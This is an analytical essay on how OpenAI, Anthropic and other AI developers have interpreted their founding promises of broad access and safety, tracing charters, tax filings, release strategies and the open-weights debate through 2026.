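# Broad access and safety in AI developers' founding promises

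## What did the founding documents promise?

Frontier developers are companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the limit of current capability. Several of them publicly promised when they started to spread AI widely and to build it cautiously. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, made both promises when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and restated them in its 2018 Charter.

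Much of the time, a developer doesn't have to choose between broad access and safety. A program that translates menus can go to everyone. But when a system would help nearly everybody and would also help somebody who wants to do damage, the developer has to decide who gets it. OpenAI's promises about that case rest on a handful of phrases, most of them hedged.

### The texts of 2015

OpenAI introduced itself on December 11, 2015, in a short post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and their team. Their goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post that day for the Future of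 Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) included the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" (OpenAI, 2015).

The first published promise of broad access already included caution, since it called for access to be as broad as safety allowed. Brockman and Sutskever did not define "safely" or say who would judge it. Their language on research was also soft. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. They warned that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both a flawed system and a sound one that is misused.

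OpenAI's certificate of incorporation words its purpose differently from the announcement. Jonathan Levy, later OpenAI's secretary and treasurer, had filed the certificate in Delaware three days earlier. A scan accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's registry of charities. Under Article Third, OpenAI exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article also states that the technology will benefit the public, that nobody is to gain privately, and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing technology means publishing it so that anyone may use and change it.

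That clause has two hedges. "Seek to" promises only an effort, and "when applicable" requires somebody to decide when the technology qualifies, but the article has no test for that decision and doesn't name who makes it. The clause is therefore weaker than a commitment to publish everything, though if it promised nothing, it is unclear why Levy included it. The article also doesn't mention safety, so a reader with only the certificate would have to guess that danger was one of the reasons for holding something back.

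OpenAI made less guarded promises in other filings. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes the 2016 application for tax exemption in which OpenAI told the US tax authority that it intended to make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis", would share its software under open source licenses, and had no plan to play any role in developing commercial products. In the 2017 California form, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

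The California form also changes what is to be distributed, from AI in the 2015 announcement to "AI's benefits". This change is important because a developer can distribute benefits while keeping the AI to itself.

### The Charter of 2018

In the Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this outcome. The Charter is a public statement of principles, separate from the certificate, but it has some official standing because the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires OpenAI's for-profit company to publish it.

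OpenAI's Charter groups its commitments under four headings, starting with "Broadly distributed benefits". Under this heading, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes to a beneficiary, is to humanity. Nothing under this heading entitles anyone to use, download or inspect a system.

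The two dangers in that quoted phrase can also require opposite remedies. To prevent harmful uses, a developer keeps a capable system away from some people, which leaves more power with those who still have it, always including the developer. The word "unduly" allows some concentration of power, but the Charter doesn't specify how much.

Under "Long-term safety," OpenAI commits to doing the research that would make AGI safe and to getting the rest of the field to adopt it. The promises of safety and broad access fit together well here, since a cautious developer wants to share its safety research. The same section contains the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI commits to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. The stated reason is fear that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions.

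That fear is in tension with the next section, "Technical leadership", where OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". A reasonable argument for this is that a laboratory that has fallen behind has little influence over how anyone deploys AGI. But an organization that must stay at the front is also competing in the race it worries about.

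OpenAI's Charter addresses openness directly under "Cooperative orientation". It promises to provide public goods, which in 2018 meant publishing most of OpenAI's research. It also forecasts that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards will matter more. The Charter never uses the term "open source". To OpenAI's credit, anyone who joined or supported it after 2018 could know that it expected to publish less, and why. But OpenAI didn't say how much it would withhold or what would justify withholding it, so the forecast gives outsiders very little to hold it to.

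### Four things that "broad access" can mean

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different aims that AI companies have in mind when they talk about democratizing AI. Promises of broad access can be sorted by the same four aims.

One form of broad access is sharing research and weights so that other people can build on them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam.

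Letting everyone use the product is a more modest aim, because a person who types a question into ChatGPT gets an answer but not the technology behind it.

Sharing the wealth from AI doesn't require giving people access to it. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone a basic income. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself in advance to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they passed a very high level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output.

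Sharing control means giving the people AI affects a say in how companies build, use and release it, whether through legislation or through panels of randomly chosen citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" should be widely and fairly shared.

Broad access to an AI system, a share in its benefits and a say in its rules do not have to go together. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much use for it, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A small vetted group could run the tool while the medicines went to anyone who needed them. A company can also make a chatbot available to everyone without giving any of them a say in its rules.

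OpenAI's early texts touch on all four, unevenly.

| What others get | Closest wording in OpenAI's texts, 2015 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Research and weights | Certificate: "seek to open source technology"; tax application: research "freely available to the public" |
| Use of the product | Announcement: AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Wealth and other benefits | California form: "AI's benefits"; Charter: "for the benefit of all" |
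| Control over decisions | Charter: avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" |

Which row a document belongs in is partly a matter of judgment, and the 2015 announcement would fit the first row about as well as the second. The row on control has the least support. A commitment not to help anyone concentrate power doesn't give anyone a vote, and the Charter commits OpenAI to using its own influence on behalf of humanity, with humanity as the beneficiary.

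### How a developer can release a model

Developers put these aims into practice when they decide how to release an AI system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open and describes a tension between spreading power through openness and limiting harm through closedness. Four terms cover most of the ways developers release their systems.

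A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can study such a model closely. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or recall the copies.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people send it requests through a web page or a programming interface. The developer can monitor use and withdraw access, and governments can force it to withdraw access. In 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic, another frontier developer, to suspend two of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company later restored access to one of them for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval.

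Restricted access limits a release to users whom the developer selects or vets. It works much better when the developer hosts the model than when users download it. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers it approved case by case, and Seger and colleagues recount that somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, with time between them to study the effects. The steps can be model sizes, as when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. They can also be degrees of openness. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing papers first, then hosted access, and finally the weights.

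All of these leave the choice with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the main proposals for graded release for this, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead. Without a similar arrangement, even a very generous release policy shares use or weights but leaves the developer in control.

### One release, four verdicts

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Such a model can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic chose to offer only restricted, hosted access. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up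 to $100 million in usage credits.

As a way of spreading benefits this worked rather well. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Whenever someone fixes one of these, people who have never heard of the model are safer. (Fixing had become the slow part, by Anthropic's own account.)

Anthropic deliberately did not let everyone use the product. The company was then giving access to about 150 more organizations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind.

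Outside researchers were also at a disadvantage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that they could work only with public models, and gives one test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Anthropic's best public model 38.1. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that if only a closed group has the model, the public cannot tell whether it reduces the total work of securing software or just moves that work onto the people who maintain the software.

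Another issue is who controls access. Anthropic decided who got a head start, and its launch partners were mostly very large firms. A week later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objected to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its own program used identity checks and published criteria, and was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and also began by giving its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted users.

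Open weights would have reversed most of these verdicts. Any researcher with enough computing power could have studied Mythos Preview without a company's permission. But attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders, while thousands of flaws were still unpatched, and nobody could have taken it back. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). That seems right for this model at that moment. But the argument for the restriction rests on avoided harm and shared benefits, and the release could hardly be called broad access in any of the other three meanings.

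### Three ways to read promises that conflict

A developer that has promised breadth and caution, and cannot deliver both, can read its promises in three ways.

A founding document can rank access and safety, so that one takes priority whenever they conflict. The most natural reading of the 2015 announcement is that AI should be spread only as far as safety allows. Seger and colleagues instead rank shared control first. If the public would choose to limit access, they argue, that choice "takes precedence" over wide use, wide development and shared profits. Ranking gives definite answers, but the lower-ranked goals may never be met. Nearly every release carries some risk, so a developer that put safety strictly first could withhold everything forever without breaking its promise.

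A developer can remove the conflict between broad access and safety by redefining one of the promises. If broad access means shared benefits, then restricting Mythos Preview broke no promise of access. OpenAI's shift from distributing AI to distributing "AI's benefits" has this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Safety can be redefined too. OpenAI describes releasing successive models to the public, so that the developer and society learn from each, as iterative deployment, and on that view wide release is part of how AI becomes safe. Some redefinitions are honest, since most people care more about getting a medicine than about running the software that found it. But a redefined promise is still a promise only if the developer could break it.

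It can also make one promise depend on stated conditions, so that access widens once they are met. OpenAI's identity checks for defenders work this way. The phrase "when applicable" in the certificate has the same form but doesn't state the condition. An outsider can, in principle, check whether stated conditions hold, which is an advantage over the other readings.

In practice, the developer usually decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Within a week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of that class, to all users, and judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". When a request touches on hacking or most biology, a weaker model answers instead.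 Vetted users could get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

Anthropic did offer evidence that the safeguards were ready. Outsiders seeking a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but Anthropic had both set the condition and decided that it was met.

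## How has OpenAI's reading of its own promises changed?

OpenAI's founders privately began to narrow the meaning of "open" about three weeks after they announced the organization, but the company's public statements took years to reflect the change. By 2026 OpenAI was promising to put AI in everyone's hands, by which it mostly meant access to a service it runs.

### The email of January 2016

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair and one of its main donors. Hassabis had noticed OpenAI's founders praising open source in interviews. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post making that case. Sutskever sent Musk his thoughts on the post the same day. *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces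 the exchange, which became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

The blog post dealt with a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" and copied in Altman and Brockman.

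This reading keeps only one of the four meanings of broad access, shared benefits. Sutskever didn't mention letting the public use the system or giving it a say in the rules, and he treated publishing research as temporary. In a parenthesis, he added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", a reason unrelated to the public. When OpenAI (2024) published the email in its answer to Musk's lawsuit, it ended the main-text quotation just before that parenthesis.

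The email doesn't strictly contradict what OpenAI told the public in 2016, since an organization can share its work now and stop later. But a donor or new researcher who read only the public documents would not have known that the founders expected to stop. OpenAI disclosed the plan two years later, when it said in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

### What OpenAI told the tax authority

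OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission on its US tax return every year, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 through 2024.

| Tax years | Openness | Safety | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
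| 2018–2020 | nothing | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2021 | nothing | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | unchanged |
| 2022–2023 | nothing | adds AI that "safely benefits humanity" | unchanged |
| 2024 | nothing | nothing | "benefits all of humanity" |

In 2018, the year of the Charter, OpenAI dropped the sentence on sharing its plans. Its goal was still to help the world build safe AI, which suggests a laboratory that shares its findings. In 2021, when it already had a product to sell, its goal became to develop and deploy the technology itself. This change drew less notice than the first but seems just as important.

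The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement got most of the press coverage. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the texts listed in the article include it only for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had promised "safe" technology since 2016, however, so the 2024 return was still the first not to mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety.

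One line on a tax form is weak evidence of how OpenAI reads its promises. In the 2024 return, OpenAI repeated the mission sentence it had been using since the Charter but left out the part about safety that used to follow it. In a December post on its structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had rephrased its mission when it took on investors and still planned to fulfill it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

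Ebrahim's argument about accountability is stronger. If the stated mission doesn't mention safety, outsiders will find it harder to show that a board neglected safety. The terms of the 2025 restructuring partly offset this, since they include a safety and security committee whose powers could include halting a release (Claims Journal, 2026).

The 2024 edit also removed the promise to distribute benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which may matter more for broad access than the missing adverb. AI could benefit all of humanity while giving most people a little and a few people an enormous amount. Under the old wording, that outcome would have been a failure.

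### 2023: "We were wrong"

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its fullest statement on access up to that time. Altman's line about sharing the benefits, access and governance of AGI comes from this statement and covers three of the four meanings. He was unusually willing to share control, calling for independent audits before new releases and "public consultation for major decisions". The statement still included open-sourcing, alongside hosted access, as one of several ways to get people using AI.

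In a footnote, Altman wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". OpenAI had moved from believing it should release everything to working out how to share access and benefits safely.

Altman also argued in the post that iterative deployment lets people and governments adapt while the stakes are still fairly low, and lets developers correct mistakes before one becomes catastrophic. But he wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the gains, for example by speeding up an unsafe race. He didn't say how anyone would know when that had happened.

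Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a bit harsh, since Altman said OpenAI was already becoming more cautious. But OpenAI did leave the demanding part of its promise for the future, and it would choose the date.

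A month later OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains exam scores, a long account of risks, and a method for predicting a large model's performance from much smaller ones. It leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, and the amount of computing used. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more with selected third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

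In the Charter, OpenAI had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less. The day after the release, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for publishing less, though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). In an April 2023 talk, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, he granted that open source keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI. He said that opening up very powerful future models would be irresponsible, but that the models of the time were not that capable.

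According to its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI withheld the science behind GPT-4 in 2023 mainly for a reason it had never listed among its principles. The public could still use the model, but Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained to Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not tell where it was safe to use. Sutskever agreed that outside study has merit and said that OpenAI gave certain academic institutions access for it. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, found OpenAI's reasons for secrecy good but didn't think a company should be the one to weigh them. Her objection seems the hardest to answer, because OpenAI had a commercial stake in the decision.

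OpenAI's accounts of this period are also hard to reconcile. Sutskever told Vincent, "Flat out, we were wrong" about openness, and Altman admitted the same in a footnote. A year later, with Musk suing, OpenAI cited the 2016 email as proof that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. These accounts could both be true if the founders meant to publish everything for some years and came to regret even that. But Sutskever's reason in 2023, that AGI will be too powerful to give away, is very close to what he had written in January 2016, so if he changed his mind, he did so before OpenAI had much to publish.

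### Why broad access came to require investors

By 2024 OpenAI was describing access almost entirely as the use of its tools. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it advanced its mission "by building widely-available beneficial tools", and pointed to the free version of its chatbot, farmers in Kenya and India, and a Rhode Island hospital group that had simplified its consent forms. Such tools bring real benefits to people who would have gotten little out of a research paper.

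This kind of use costs money every time someone asks a question. Citing that cost in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman argued that making the services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He wrote that people wanted far more AI than OpenAI could supply, so the company had to limit use and run its systems slowly, and that better systems would increase demand further. OpenAI would raise the money by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders, and by replacing capped returns with ordinary stock.

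OpenAI's need for capital justifies dropping the cap only if investors putting in such sums "need conventional equity", as OpenAI had claimed in December 2024. That claim is plausible. Donations could not have paid for a service the size of ChatGPT. The nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash donations over its whole life, and by late 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, most of them for free.

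But the case for capital holds only if access means using OpenAI's service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them pays to run the model. The developer still has to pay for training, which is expensive, but it doesn't need trillions of dollars to serve the world. Altman did write that OpenAI wanted to "open source very capable models", but he listed this among several wishes, and the case for capital doesn't depend on it.

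The argument also doesn't address the earlier safety case for the cap. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman defended the cap on returns as a restraint, without which OpenAI might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In the 2025 letter, he wrote that a cap made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many projects. He didn't say what would replace the cap as a restraint. A company with many rivals would seem more tempted to release early, so competition hardly makes the restraint less necessary.

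In his letter, Altman also recalled that many people around OpenAI in the early days thought only "a few trusted people" should hold AI, and he presented putting it in everyone's hands as something OpenAI realized later. This is an odd account, because the founders promised broad distribution in their first public statement, and in June 2015 Altman had written to Musk that the distributed version of the future seemed the safest. Probably the founders disagreed, and the announcement reflected the more generous view. Altman favored wide distribution before OpenAI had a business that profited from it, which counts in his favor.

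### "Our principles", April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, begins with a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. OpenAI wants the second, and aims to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. The document then lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

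Altman covers three of the four meanings of access. He covers use under empowerment, and wealth under universal prosperity, where he suggests that governments may need new economic models to share that wealth. He covers control under democratization, writing that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". That wording still allows the labs a share of the decisions, and he describes no procedure for giving anyone else a share. The fourth meaning, sharing research and weights, was the oldest of OpenAI's promises and has disappeared. Altman mentions weights only when he recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing those of GPT-2.

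Altman puts his rule for hard cases under empowerment. OpenAI will give users wide latitude but minimize harm by "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", and it will relax its limits as evidence comes in. Taken literally, this is a strong commitment to restrict a model first and open it up when there is evidence that doing so is safe. It is difficult to carry out because, according to OpenAI, much of the useful evidence comes from releasing models and watching what people do with them, so a company that waited for all the evidence would never collect it. Releasing in small steps is a sensible solution, but it requires relaxing some limits before the evidence is in, and Altman doesn't say how much.

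Altman's only historical example of caution doesn't support the rule. OpenAI once worried about the weights of GPT-2, and he writes that "obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry", though it led the company to iterative deployment. But a worry can be reasonable at the time even if it later proves unfounded. Altman put it better a year earlier in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, where he conceded that OpenAI had been too conservative but added that being "a little bit conservative when you don't know is not a terrible thing".

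Under adaptability, Altman writes that he is "quite confident" universal prosperity will remain important, but that he can imagine periods when "we have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". By resilience he means society's defenses against what AI makes possible, such as medical countermeasures that work against any new pathogen. In such a period, people would lose some of their use of AI but keep their claim to its benefits. Sutskever had also put benefits ahead of use in 2016.

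Altman deserves credit for admitting the conflict, which OpenAI's founders did not do in 2015. He also promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. But they can't predict the trade-off, because he sets no threshold or time limit for it and names no judge other than OpenAI.

Altman doesn't mention the Charter itself, its definition of AGI, its primary duty to humanity or the publishing of research. He replaces the stop-and-assist clause, a commitment that came with an example of what would trigger it, with an expectation that there will be "periods" when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) compares the two texts and finds that the emphasis has moved from the long-term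 safety of AGI to power and prosperity in the present.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* also points out that Altman offers a choice between a few companies holding power and the people holding it, leaving out a world with many competing providers. On his terms, OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still call the result decentralized.

This criticism seems right about the April text. Even if a billion people can use a model, the company that controls it can raise the price, change the model's behavior or close an account. Later statements partly answer the criticism. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that many people, companies, communities and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", and set the goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. In November, Altman and Brockman added in OpenAI's *People must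 remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and also proposed limits on superintelligence.

OpenAI kept the Charter on its website when it published the new principles. The full 2018 text was still there on June 24, 2026, introduced as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and no report of its removal had appeared by early December. But a public policy agenda that the company issued in early June 2026 states that "five core principles" guide its work and does not mention the Charter (OpenAI, 2026). Neither page explains which set of principles prevails if they conflict.

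### Experience or commercial interest?

OpenAI explains most of these changes as things it learned. Critics like Ebrahim explain them by money. Both explanations fit some of the dates.

Neither explanation accounts well for the first step. In January 2016 OpenAI had no product, no revenue and almost no results, so Sutskever had little experience to learn from and no market to protect. An argument about AI takeoff persuaded him. If self-interest played any part, it favored openness, because openness helped OpenAI hire.

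Over the next two years, the financial and safety explanations become hard to separate. According to OpenAI's timeline of its dealings with Musk, it discovered in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars, and the agreement to create a for-profit came that summer. The promise to "openly share" disappeared from the tax return for 2018. This order is consistent with the need for capital driving the change, but Sutskever had given a safety reason for the same change a year before the money problem came up, and OpenAI repeated that reason in the Charter.

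OpenAI's case is strongest on iterative deployment. It had fears about GPT-2, released the model, and later admitted that those fears had been misplaced. It also reports learning from its first product how different safety in the real world is from what it had expected in the lab. In OpenAI's tenth-anniversary post, Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever". Nobody could have learned how hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot by keeping it in a laboratory. OpenAI also strengthened the safety language in its tax returns in 2021 and 2022, after it had started selling products, which counts against the view that commerce simply displaced safety.

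But OpenAI learned this lesson from a product it built for commercial reasons. It wrote that by 2020 it had to show investors that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, "so we built our first product", and that it learned about real-world safety in the process. The lesson can still be true, but it implied that what OpenAI needed to do for money was also the safe thing to do, and a company should check a lesson like that more carefully than most.

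The commercial explanation is strongest on secrecy. Sutskever's remark to Vincent is direct testimony, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the business motive. The learning explanation doesn't seem to account for why the secrecy continued. The 2016 argument for withholding the science depended on a hard takeoff, but by 2025, The Decoder reported, OpenAI expected AGI to come through gradual improvements rather than a sudden breakthrough. If experience alone had set the policy, OpenAI should have resumed publishing some of the science. Other dangers, such as help with making pathogens, could justify continued secrecy about some methods, but they don't obviously justify withholding a model's size.

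Altman has also given different reasons for making OpenAI a nonprofit. In 2017 he said it was because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that critics quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. In the 2025 interview with Stratechery, he said it was because the founders expected to be a research lab and had no plan for a product. These reasons can both be true, but the 2017 one is a principle, which a change of business plan would not normally cancel, while the 2025 one describes a circumstance that had passed.

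But commercial interest has not always reduced access. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave free users a leading model and let them read its reasoning. Altman told Stratechery that this made him "really think differently" about what OpenAI offers for free, and he agreed that OpenAI should make some models freely available. He also said that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. A company with that view has a strong reason to let the whole world use its product, but much less reason to explain how the product works or to let anyone else decide the rules. OpenAI's promises have roughly followed this pattern since 2020. Experience can explain the decision to release models gradually, but commercial interest better explains why OpenAI came to talk about use more than any other kind of access.

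## How have other developers read access and caution together?

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the companies were reacting to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

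Anthropic and Meta both say that AI should benefit everyone and that it could be very dangerous, but they disagree about the source of the danger. Anthropic worries about powerful models reaching the wrong people, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more concerned that too few people will have them.

### Anthropic's case for building and withholding

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This makes humanity the beneficiary, as OpenAI's Charter does, but it gives nobody a right to use a model, download it or help decide its rules.

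*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest early statement, contains one sentence about breadth. In it, Anthropic left the task of ensuring that the benefits are "broadly and evenly distributed across society" to policymakers and researchers, whom it hoped to help with its research on AI's social effects.

In the document, Anthropic gave four reasons why a company afraid of advanced AI should build it. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model help train itself to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

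Anthropic admitted that it faces a difficult trade-off. Safety research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. OpenAI had the same problem in its Charter, where it wanted both to avoid a race and to stay at the frontier.

But a laboratory could study frontier models in private, so an argument for building them doesn't by itself justify selling them. Anthropic came closest to making a case for selling when it wrote that a careful organization needs practice at putting safety research into real systems. It added that if safety methods also make models more useful, other developers have a reason to invest in those methods. Both points are reasonable, but the more obvious reason to sell is money. The document hardly discusses it, even though Anthropic expected the computation used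 to train the largest models to grow around 1,000-fold in five years, which somebody had to pay for.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also left most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress.

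Anthropic made a real sacrifice by giving up the chance to launch Claude before ChatGPT. But its condition for releasing Claude depended on what other companies did. Once OpenAI had released a strong chatbot, Anthropic would add less to the race by releasing its own, whether or not Claude had become any safer. If every developer followed this rule, the least cautious one would determine how soon the others released their models.

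Critics accuse Anthropic of abandoning a stronger promise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic argues that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

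*Core views* only partly supports this charge. In it, Anthropic said it would be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which falls well short of a promise never to lead. The example of the first Claude does suggest a company that preferred to follow, and someone who heard the same thing in conversation could fairly have taken it as policy. If the leaders made the promise only in private, though, outsiders have little to hold them to. (Anthropic's written commitments to pause, which it has since changed, are a separate matter.)

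### Anthropic's position on open weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost users nothing beyond the computing power to run them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its own army.

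Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights matter more here because developers can't monitor or withdraw an open model. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from startups and universities. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, that might make them safer.

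This rule would probably be harder on open models than on closed ones, even though its wording treats them alike. A company can pass a misuse test with a hosted model by putting filters around it, but a tester of an open model has to assume that users will remove the filters. That seems fair if the extra danger is real, but makers of open models are likely to see the proposal as less neutral than it looks.

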